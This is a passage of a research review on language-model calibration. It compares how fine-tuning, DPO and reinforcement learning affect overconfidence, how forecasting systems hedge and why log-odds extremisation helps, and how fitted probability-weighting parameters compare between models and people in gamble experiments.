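A tuned model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so comparing it with the base model cannot show which stage made calibration worse. There is a theoretical reason to suspect preference training and reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) starts from cross-entropy, the pretraining loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model puts 70% on its most probable answer to questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could lower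 its loss by moving some probability from those answers to others. Long training should remove an error so easily corrected, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, but DPO and reinforcement learning do not, so nothing in them corrects such an error.

Nakkiran and colleagues took 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 experiments on models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest. Tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were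 better calibrated.

The theory also predicts that reasoning step by step can harm calibration, because a model cannot reliably predict its answer before working through the problem. Base models that reasoned through grade-school math problems were miscalibrated, as predicted, but they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though it often made up only a modest share of the 50 answers.

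In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 22,267 factual questions to follow Tülu 3 through all its stages. They called an answer near-certain if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The last column of the table shows the share of near-certain answers that were wrong.

| Stage of Tülu 3 | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Near-certain answers that were wrong |
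|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

If a model is well calibrated, at most about 5% of its near-certain answers should be wrong. This limit is approximate because the average probability of an answer's tokens is higher than the probability of the whole answer when it is several tokens long. The base model met this standard, and each later training stage moved the model further from it. The number of near-certain mistakes rose most during DPO, but supervised fine-tuning had already doubled the error rate among near-certain answers. Other tables in the paper give different accuracies and counts for the same models, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

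Supervised fine-tuning looks fairly harmless in the Mistral family and harmful in Tülu 3. The supervised version of Llama3-8B that Leng and colleagues tested was also very overconfident before any preference training. The loss function alone doesn't determine whether fine-tuning harms calibration, because it rewards calibration only on the training text. If that text consists of fluent answers from knowledgeable people or models, the model learns to answer the same way, even on subjects where its own knowledge is weaker.

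Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about DPO. They took a Mistral-7B model that made near-certain mistakes on 7.25% of the questions and trained it further on 3,000 preference pairs. One pass over the pairs barely changed this rate (7.32%), but eight passes raised it to 10.8%. When they limited how far training could widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, the rate after eight passes was 7.0%. This supports the argument that DPO causes overconfidence because its loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

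This is weaker evidence about human taste because the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the answers. The DPO models in the Mistral family learned from the same dataset. Any method that widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers without limit could have this effect, whoever chose the preferred answers.

Overconfidence also affects the agreement between samples. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions on which tuned models had made near-certain mistakes, and 68% of these mistakes recurred as the same false answer. Disagreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in tuned models, hardly better than chance. Asking a tuned model the same question several times is therefore a poor way to find out whether it is guessing.

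### Rewards for checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers removes human preferences from the reward, but it can also leave models overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not penalise guessing. A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0. They found that ordinary training with this reward harmed calibration. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that models become overconfident in wrong answers. They argue that the changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error.

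Two studies from Amazon suggest that this training often preserves existing overconfidence and adds little to it. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on questions with known answers, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a reward for correctness. They tested the models on two sets of commonsense questions and two sets of prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.244 as accuracy rose from 67% to 74%, while average confidence stayed at about 97% or 98%. Supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples lowered ECE to 0.074.

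*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B with three methods on the same data, which covered seven standard tasks. Confidence was the token probability of the chosen label for some tasks, and the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer for others. The last column is again accuracy plus ECE, an upper bound on average confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
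|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 94.5% |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 94.1% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 93.0% |

In *Know When You're Wrong*, ECE fell with both GRPO and DPO, although according to the abstract both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. AUROC stayed the same with GRPO and dropped slightly with DPO. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy while confidence hardly changed.

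The model's starting point may explain much of the disagreement with Damani and colleagues. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning when Xie and colleagues received it, and its confidence had little room to rise. To see why training did not lower that confidence, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 attempts at each question from the Qwen3 models before further training. In at least 94% of the attempts, the model gave its final answer a token probability above 99%. Training can only reinforce attempts that the model makes, and hardly any of these had lower confidence.

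Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning that comes before the answer. Once a model's reasoning has concluded that the answer is B, the model is almost certain to output the letter B next, however doubtful the reasoning was. The token probability then measures how reliably the model repeats its own conclusion, and is only weak evidence of whether that conclusion is right. An ECE measured after reasoning is therefore not directly comparable with one measured when the model answers immediately.

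The point at which researchers measure confidence can change which training method looks best. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a tuned Qwen2.5-7B model different kinds of further training on the same mathematics problems. Before any reasoning, the confidence of the copy trained by reinforcement learning had an average AUROC of 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the original model, so this copy tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. When confidence was measured after complete solutions, the ranking reversed. Taking a vote among only the most confident tenth of the reinforcement-trained copy's solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the accuracy of the copy with supervised fine-tuning from 59.8% to 54.4%. These results show how well confidence ranks answers, and a model can rank its answers well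 while being overconfident about all of them.

### Fine-tuning as a repair

Xiao and colleagues propose that overconfidence comes from preference collapse. If so, brief training with an ordinary cross-entropy loss should reduce it. They fine-tuned four overconfident models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions paired with the correct answer letters, and tested them on 2,000 others from the same three collections. For comparison, they applied temperature scaling to the original models.

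| Model | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Accuracy rose by one to four points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions from outside the training collections, fine-tuning also reduced ECE in all four models, for example from 0.133 to 0.023 in OLMo 2. The fine-tuned models kept most of what they had learned in preference training. When GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the original models, the fine-tuned models' answers won between 46% and 62% of the time.

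The success of the repair does not prove that preference collapse caused the overconfidence, because cross-entropy training on correct letters would improve the calibration of an overconfident model whatever the cause. Vicuna had an ECE of 0.142, and although Xiao and colleagues list it as a model trained with RLHF, its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared.

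Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers. This raised Tülu 3's accuracy on the familiar collections from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 even though they added a term to the loss to keep it low. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy was no higher than with the simpler repair. They explain the higher ECE with a theory that a model can reach perfect calibration without losing accuracy only while its accuracy is below a certain threshold. But a model of any accuracy can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, so the threshold is better read as a limit on what this kind of training achieves in practice.

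### Different distortions in token and stated probabilities

On multiple-choice questions, researchers rescale the token probabilities of the options to add up to 100%. A model that assigns too much probability to its top option must therefore assign too little to the others, which is extremisation. The weights people give to probabilities in gambles, by contrast, have a log-odds slope of roughly 0.4 to 0.65, and tuning does not make token probabilities resemble this human curve.

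Yes-or-no judgments show the same pattern, even though the model's confidence in different answers doesn't have to add up to 100%. Xie and colleagues found that the confidence of tuned models drops toward zero where accuracy is low and jumps to nearly one where accuracy passes a certain level. On the factual questions in TriviaQA, the original Qwen3-4B gave 25% of its answers a confidence below 10%, about 69% a confidence of 90% or more, and only about 6% a confidence in between. Only 54% of all its answers were right, so at most 78% of the answers in the top group could have been right. After supervised fine-tuning, fewer than 2% of the answers had a confidence below 10%, and most were in the middle range.

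A single slope does not fully describe the distortion. Temperature scaling changes only the slope, and it left errors of 0.06 to 0.11 in the four models that Xiao and colleagues tested. A single temperature worked well for Kadavath and colleagues, perhaps because their assistant had gone through lighter or simpler training.

The probabilities that tuned models state can be too high even for unlikely answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues added up the confidence that tuned models gave to the four options of a question when each was presented as the model's own answer. The total should be 100%, but it averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked. The average option thus received 50% to 79%, although only one in four was right. Some wrong options that the models rated near 0% when they appeared in the user's turn rose to as much as 60% when they appeared in the model's. Extremisation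 would have lowered these probabilities. The upward shift changes the intercept of the log-odds line, and it fits the preference for high confidence scores that Leng and colleagues found in reward models. For unlikely answers, it can look like the compression of the human curve, because both raise low probabilities.

Token and stated probabilities can diverge because stated probabilities also draw on other information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined the activity inside a Gemma model just after it finished its answer. This activity explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not account for. A model can therefore hold information about its chance of being right that is not reflected in the probability of its answer.

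This may help explain why stated probabilities were better calibrated than the models' own probabilities in ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the questions mattered too. Tian and colleagues asked for the probability of an answer the model had chosen, where a high number is often right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked about options the model would have rejected, where a tendency to give high numbers harms calibration most.

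## Do tuned models hedge when they forecast events?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, among others, found that tuned models are usually overconfident on exam questions. But researchers who use the same kind of model to forecast elections, prices or sports results often report that the models hedge, keeping their probabilities too close to 50%. In forecasting, a model judges a claim that someone else wrote instead of its own answer, and nobody can look up the outcome yet. The model also states its forecast as a number, so any compression toward 50% would appear directly in that number.

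### The safety-training hypothesis

The system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searched news archives and had two versions of GPT-4 reason about the articles. It combined six forecasts using a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging. On 914 yes-or-no questions that opened after the models' training data ended, its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined human forecasts from the sites that posed the questions.

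On a separate set of questions, the system beat this human crowd when the crowd was unsure, scoring 0.199 to the crowd's 0.246 (lower is better) where the crowd gave probabilities between 30% and 70%. It did worse than the crowd when the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training had taught the model to hedge, but they did not test this.

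Their system was nevertheless well calibrated. Its forecasts were somewhat compressed, with events forecast near 0% happening less often than predicted and events forecast near 100% happening more often. But the error was small enough that standard corrections did not improve the forecasts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Approaching human level forecasting with language models* pointed out that this undermines the hypothesis. If events the system forecasts at 30% happen 30% of the time, its forecasts fairly reflect the information it has. The crowd's forecast may be 3% because the crowd has found better information.

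The system's design could also have made it cautious. Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned one of the two GPT-4 versions on forecasts that had beaten the crowd. To prevent overconfidence, they discarded any forecast that differed from the crowd's by more than 15 percentage points and averaged the rest with the crowd's. They prompted the other version to check whether it was over- or underconfident.

### Multiplying log-odds by √3

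The best-known evidence for hedging comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Bridgewater AIA Labs, an investment firm's research group. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model research each question ten times independently. They tested the system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, which regularly publishes new questions drawn from prediction markets and public datasets. A single run scored 0.1182 on average, where lower is better, and the mean of the ten runs scored 0.1140. The averaged forecasts clustered away from 0 and 1. Multiplying the log-odds of these forecasts by √3 (about 1.73), which moves them closer to 0 or 1, improved the score to 0.1076.

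If the corrected forecast matches the true frequency, the correction improves the expected Brier score by the square of the change, shown in the table's third column. If the original forecast matches the true frequency, the correction worsens the score by the same amount. The last column gives the true frequency above which the correction helps.

| Forecast | After correction | Gain or loss in Brier score | Helps if the event happens more than |
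|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 0.005 | 63% of the time |
| 70% | 81% | 0.013 | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 0.014 | 86% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 0.006 | 94% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 0.002 | 97% |

A forecast of 95% becomes 99.4%, which cuts the stated chance of a miss from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 165 but barely changes the Brier score. In the experiment, the largest improvements came from forecasts between 60% and 80% and between 20% and 40%. The better score is therefore good evidence of compression in the middle of the scale, but weak evidence about forecasts near 0% or 100%.

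Alur and colleagues write that the hedging likely comes from RLHF. They give the example of a model that puts an event at 60% when its true probability is 85%. Undoing that would take a multiplier of 4.3, far more than the 2.27 that worked best for their system, so hedging of that size cannot be typical. In reasoning they reproduce, o3 was asked whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle a month later. It calculated a weekly risk of about 0.13%, which implies a 99.4% chance that the record would last the month. It answered 97%, and its stated reason for going a point below 98% was to hedge against unknowns.

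The trace shows deliberate caution, some of it reasonable because swimmers break records mostly at major meets and the month included the Paris Olympics. In the second example, the model barely hedged, forecasting a 60% chance that a bond index would rise when the historical rate was about 61%. Alur and colleagues report that changing the prompt did little to reduce the problem.

### Is it the human curve?

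If forecasts need a multiplier of √3, their log-odds slope is 1/√3, or 0.58. The weighting curves from gambling experiments have average slopes of about 0.54 to 0.65. The multiplier that worked best for o3's forecasts, 2.27, implies a slope of 0.44, the same as the median slope in Gonzalez and Wu's experiment. This similarity doesn't by itself show that the model learned to treat probabilities as people do.

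The match is much weaker evidence than it looks. Alur and colleagues took √3 from a 2022 paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden about combining the forecasts of several experts, rather than estimating it from a model's forecasts. The results also don't determine the slope. A multiplier fitted to the other ForecastBench questions gave a score of 0.1071, hardly better than the 0.1076 with √3. One fitted to the questions that Halawi and colleagues had collected gave a worse score, 0.1104, so the best correction also depends on the questions.

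Whatever the source of the forecasts, averaging them gives a result too close to 50% when they rest on different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds independent evidence that justifies 80%. Each piece of evidence alone makes the odds 4 to 1, so together they make the odds 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%. Events with that average will happen 94% of the time, even though each forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Doubling the log-odds of the average corrects this. If the forecasters have all read the same articles, the average needs no correction, and if their evidence partly overlaps, it needs a smaller one.

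Averaging also pulls a forecast toward 50% when most runs are close to 0% or 100% and one goes wrong. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives an example with five runs of a model, where four forecast 95% and the fifth fails and defaults to 50%. The mean is 86%, but averaging the log-odds gives 91% because that scale gives more weight to the confident runs. This effect was probably small for o3, since the median of its ten runs, which a stray forecast barely affects, scored 0.1138, almost the same as the mean.

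Human forecasts needed the same correction. Alur and colleagues applied a range of multipliers to the forecasts of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and 1.72 worked best. These forecasts were also aggregates, the median of about eight people per question. The superforecasters and the model might both have a habit of hedging, but aggregation alone could explain the result, because combining forecasts from people who know different things compresses them toward 50%. The experiment does not show how much correction a single superforecaster or a single run of o3 would need.

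### The 2026 reversal

A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan et al., 2026), also co-written by Rohan Alur, reported the opposite result. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast newer questions from ForecastBench. Multiplying its log-odds by √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
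| What the researchers corrected | Mean of ten runs | A single run |
| Brier score before | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

The reversal does not mean that GPT-5.1 was overconfident. The last column of the earlier table implies that multiplying by √3 helps only if the forecasts need a multiplier of at least 1.2 to 1.4, depending on the forecast. GPT-5.1's probabilities could have been compressed so slightly that the correction overshot and made them worse.

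The difference in method may be enough to explain the result. The formulas and scores in the paper by Yuan and colleagues show that the corrected forecasts were single runs, although one passage describes them as ensemble means. They tested the mean of ten runs separately, and it scored 0.1417. Single runs are noisier than a mean and have not been compressed by averaging. The gap between the scores for single runs and for the mean implies that the noise had a standard deviation averaging about 11 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and about 7 for o3.

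Extremising a noisy forecast amplifies the noise. Near 50%, multiplying log-odds by √3 also multiplies differences in probability by √3, so it triples the variance. GPT-5.1's noise had a variance of about 0.011, and the correction raised the Brier score by only 0.0025, so the extra noise could easily account for the increase. The correction might still have improved the mean of ten runs, but Yuan and colleagues do not report that test. Alur and colleagues do not report the correction for single runs of o3. Those two results would largely settle whether noise explains the worse score.

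The prompt probably doesn't explain this result. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that its score would reward precision and penalise overconfidence. If this instruction had any effect, it should have made the model more cautious, and the correction would then have helped more.

The type of question could matter, and ForecastBench mixes very different types. Many are about whether a share price will rise, and Murphy found that none of the methods he compared beat chance on these. If a model gives a 60% probability to what is really a coin toss, raising the forecast to 67% adds to the error. Murphy also found overconfidence on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfidence on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic and other statistics. But in his main system, a simple statistical method made the DBnomics forecasts without the language model, so this underconfidence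 is not evidence about tuning.

Some evidence suggests that the benefit of correction also depends on the model. Murphy fitted a slope and an intercept to forecasts from Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no clear overall gain. In preliminary tests, the same kind of correction brought small gains for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and larger ones when the model could not see the market's forecast. Murphy combined five runs of Gemini by averaging their log-odds. Separate runs within his system had a standard deviation of only about 3 points on market questions, so averaging compressed the forecasts very little. The lack of a clear gain fits the view that the size of the correction depends on how much the combined forecasts disagree.

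### Other tests of event forecasts

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) checked the probabilities that models gave to home wins, draws and away wins in football matches. Averaged over seven model versions, the forecasts roughly matched the observed frequencies. They were off in some probability ranges, but not consistently in one direction. Averaging should have made the forecasts less extreme, so the individual models may have been slightly overconfident, or they may have agreed so closely that averaging changed little.

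*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with prediction market prices, which the models had access to. The models were generally more conservative than the markets. Claude Sonnet 4 was especially unlikely to give very high probabilities, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market prices. But the comparison covers only outcomes that happened. For these outcomes, a forecaster with less information will give lower probabilities on average than a better-informed market, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

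The word "underconfident" can also describe estimates that are too low overall, rather than too close to 50%. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models estimated the chance that research would support a hypothesis. Research supported about half of the hypotheses, but before special training the models' estimates were too low on average and took only a few distinct values. Compression toward 50% would have left the average near 50%. Telling the models to start from 50% helped somewhat, as one would expect if their estimates were shifted downward.

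### Long shots and near-certainties

A human-like curve should show most clearly at the ends of the scale, where forecasting data are scarcest. Out of 100 events forecast at 95%, about five should fail to happen if the forecast is right, but fewer than one if the true probability is 99.4%. Many tests contain too few such events in any one range to distinguish these cases reliably. Software can also make a model look cautious. Murphy's system changes any submitted probability below 2% or above 98% to the nearer of those limits, but some ForecastBench questions, such as whether a swimming world record will survive, have base rates of about 99%, so no model could give the right answer to them through his system.

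Asking about both an event and its opposite gets around the shortage of outcomes, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) did this with Google's PaLM 2, using questions from a prediction market for Google employees. The model gave the events an average probability of 25%, compared with the market's 33%, and gave the reworded opposites an average of about 60%. The model's two averages add up to about 86%, so its probabilities were too low overall.

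Compression toward 50% cannot explain this, because it would raise one probability and lower the other by the same amount. Pratt and colleagues describe a bias toward predicting that things won't happen, which made PaLM 2 look better than it was because most events in such markets do not happen. The model's simplest forecasts scored 0.122 and the market scored 0.133, where lower is better. When Pratt and colleagues gave equal weight to events that happened and events that did not, the market scored 0.175 and the model 0.196. The bias was also easy to change, since the probabilities rose when the model had to explain its reasoning before answering.

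GPT-5.1 shows a different pattern. Yuan and colleagues had another model write the opposite of each event, as well as sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must occur. GPT-5.1 then forecast each outcome separately. The paper does not give the average totals, but it does report how the errors changed when every forecast was shrunk by about 5%. Those changes imply that the forecasts for an event and its opposite added up to about 103% on average, and those for the larger sets to about 128%.

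Compression would produce this contrast. It keeps the total for an event and its opposite at 100%, but inflates the total for a larger set of outcomes, because most of them have probabilities below 50%. With a slope of ½, for example, 80%, 10% and 10% become 67%, 25% and 25%, which add up to 117%. So GPT-5.1 probably overstated many unlikely outcomes, even though extremising its forecasts worsened its score on the original questions. Part of the excess may be noise, which can inflate low forecasts just as it inflates people's valuations of long shots. The totals also do not show whether the model overstated all the unlikely outcomes equally or only some of them.

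### The missing base model

To test whether safety training or RLHF causes hedging, researchers would need to compare a base model's forecasts with those of its tuned version, using the same events and articles. None of these studies did this. All 14 models that Halawi and colleagues tested were already instruction-tuned. Alur and colleagues compare several "base models", but they use the term for finished systems, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on which one can build a forecaster.

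*Do Your Own Research* (2026) uses "base" in a similar sense. It trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by reinforcement learning to search for evidence and forecast events. After one pass through about 2,100 questions, the model was better calibrated than the "untrained base" and had a lower calibration error than every commercial model in the comparison. This shows that training on outcomes can improve an existing model's calibration, but not how earlier preference training had affected it.

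Forecasters trained on outcomes, without human judgments of their answers, can still differ in calibration depending on the reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained forecasters with five different rewards, including the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes much more heavily. Although all five reward honest probabilities, the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error.

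## Do language models weight given probabilities as people do?

When a model chooses between gambles, the question gives it the probabilities, as it did for the students in the 1992 experiment. The model does not have to estimate them, as it would when forecasting an event, so any distortion comes from how it uses the numbers. Experiments with gambles therefore allow the closest comparison with the inverse-S curve, although a model's choices do not show what probability it would state for a claim of its own.

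### From choices to γ

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, offered models pairs of lotteries designed for a 2010 study in Vietnam. In one pair, option K pays $40 with a 30% chance and $10 otherwise, and option U pays $93 with a 10% chance and $5 otherwise. On average K pays $19 and U pays $13.80, so a model that maximises expected value picks K. The 1992 curve for gains, with γ at 0.61, gives the 30% chance a weight of 32% and the 10% chance a weight of 19%. If the value of money is proportional to its amount, K is then worth about $19.60 and U about $21.40, so a person with that curve picks U.

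One choice isn't enough to determine γ, because someone who loves large prizes would also pick U. Wang and colleagues therefore used 14 versions of this pair, with U's prize rising from $68 to $1,700. In a second series, K was a 90% chance of $40 and otherwise $30, while U was a 70% chance of a larger prize and otherwise $5. Someone with the inverse-S curve switches to U early in the first series, where U's prize is unlikely, and late in the second, where K's better prize is nearly certain. Risk aversion delays the switch in both series, so comparing them can separate risk aversion from probability weighting.

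Researchers then search for the γ that best reproduces the choices, along with an exponent σ for the value of money and often a constant β for decisiveness:

chance of choosing K = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of K − value of U)))

When β is near zero, the formula predicts that the model is equally likely to choose either option, and as β becomes large, it predicts that the model almost always chooses the one with the higher weighted value.

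### Reasoning models, conversational models and people

The largest comparison with people is by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* They gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same three choices, once with the amounts as gains and once as losses:

- a 33% chance of $100, or a 34% chance of $96
- an 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $4.

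The models answered several versions of each question, ten times per version. The versions differed in the order of the options and in whether the model had to explain its choice.

The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, chose much like an expected-value maximiser, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Neither group closely resembled people. Among the seven leading 2025 models in the study, the highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

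Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the split between conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, while its mathematics-trained version behaved like the reasoning models. Conversational models also changed their choices much more than reasoning models or people did when the two options swapped places.

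Ge and colleagues then fitted the 1992 weighting formula to the choices twice, treating losses differently each time. Their main version lets decisiveness differ between gains and losses. The standard version has one decisiveness constant and a separate constant for loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses. The last column comes from another test, in which the models and people saw lists of past payoffs instead of probabilities.

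| γ for | Main version | Standard version | Lists of payoffs, main version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 1.30 | 0.74 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.92 |

In the first column, six of the seven models have a γ between 0.80 and 0.89, close to the 0.79 for people. A γ of 0.81 turns 10% into 14% and 90% into 84%, which is a log-odds slope of about 0.79. At face value, the models have a mild version of the human curve.

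### Why the match means little

The raw choices contradict that reading. GPT-5.1 almost always took the option with the higher expected value and people often did not, yet their fitted constants are nearly the same. σ is 0.87 for both, and γ is 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and 0.79 for people. In the formula, that 0.02 difference in γ is enough to make an 80% chance of $5,000 slightly better than a sure $3,500 with GPT-5.1's values and slightly worse with the human values.

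Very different values of γ can also produce identical choices. The formula picks the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs when σ is 0.87 and γ is 0.81, when both are 1 (no distortion), and when σ is 1.33 and γ is 1.16, the values fitted to a reasoning version of Olmo 3. Choices on three pairs of gambles therefore cannot show whether a model that follows expected value has a curve that bends like the human one, bends the other way or is straight.

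The uncertainty estimates show the same problem. The 95% interval for human γ runs from 0.01 to 2.21, and the interval for GPT-5.1, 1.14 to 1.22, doesn't contain the model's own estimate of 0.81. Ge and colleagues warn that human γ falls to 0.13 in the standard version, which they attribute to the difficulty of separating loss aversion from decisiveness when every outcome is a loss. The 1992 formula breaks down at that value, giving a 90% chance an implausible weight of about 1.5%. These problems undermine the agreement on γ, but not the finding that reasoning models follow expected value, which rests on the choices themselves.

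Each list of payoffs contained 20 or 100 results drawn from the same gambles, so a model had to infer the chances by counting. Reasoning models from the leading laboratories changed little with these lists, while conversational models moved away from expected value and became somewhat more like people. Many models came closer to expected value when the list was longer. Part of the weighting measured by the formula in these tests may therefore be due to poor counting or an unlucky sample.

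### Other estimates

Wang and colleagues used 35 pairs of gambles that were better suited to the purpose, and sampled each model's choice 256 times per pair. Their estimates of γ vary far more than those of Ge and colleagues.

| Model | γ | Average error in predicted choice rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 16 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 33 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 13 points |
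| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.87 | 16 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 | 26 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.89 | 12 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.65 | 5 points |

The human benchmark for γ, from the Vietnamese study, is 0.69. Wang and colleagues considered a fit unreliable if its average error exceeded 20 points or the formula was hardly better than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B failed both tests, so their γ values of 0.75 and 0.90 are not evidence of a stable pattern, even though they look human.

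High values of γ also need careful interpretation, because in the 1992 formula a γ well above 1 does not produce the mirror image of the human curve. A γ of 3.65 lowers every probability, giving a 10% chance a weight of 0.03%, a 50% chance 13% and a 90% chance 76%. This is pessimism about winning, whereas extremisation would have raised the 90%.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B, and its estimated γ depended heavily on the formula. Wang and colleagues obtained 3.65 with the standard version, while Ge and colleagues obtained 3.59 with the standard version and 0.75 with their main one. The model therefore appears either to ignore long shots or to overweight them, depending on how the researchers describe losses and randomness. Wang and colleagues also fixed β at 1, so σ reflects both the randomness of a model's choices and its attitude to money.

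They told the open models to answer without reasoning, and allowed GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason but not to calculate expected values. These instructions make the task more like a quick human judgment, but they prevent the behaviour that Ge and colleagues found most characteristic of reasoning models.

Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine assistants choose between gambles and sure amounts as part of a study of how models rate the feelings that money would bring (*The psychophysics of affect in large language models*). Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure amount. Weighting a 50% chance below one half, as the human curve does, would produce that preference, but so would an ordinary dislike of risk. Because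 every gamble was a coin toss, the study can't separate these explanations or show how weights vary with probability.

Some claims that models follow prospect theory concern their response to the wording of gains and losses, rather than their weighting of probabilities. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models stories with three options of equal average value, worded as chances to gain or as threats of loss. In a story about a championship final, the models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% of the time when the score was level. The effect reversed in a story about changing jobs, and in tests with two of the models it vanished when Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation. These results leave open whether models weight probabilities as people do, but they suggest that human-like choices depend on a recognisable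 human situation, which bare lotteries mostly lack.

### The effect of each training stage

Ge and colleagues report the closest available test of preference training in an appendix. They ran the same gambles on copies of Olmo 3 saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The conversational version of Olmo 3 is called "Instruct" and the reasoning version is called "Think".

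| γ for | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct, stated chances | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
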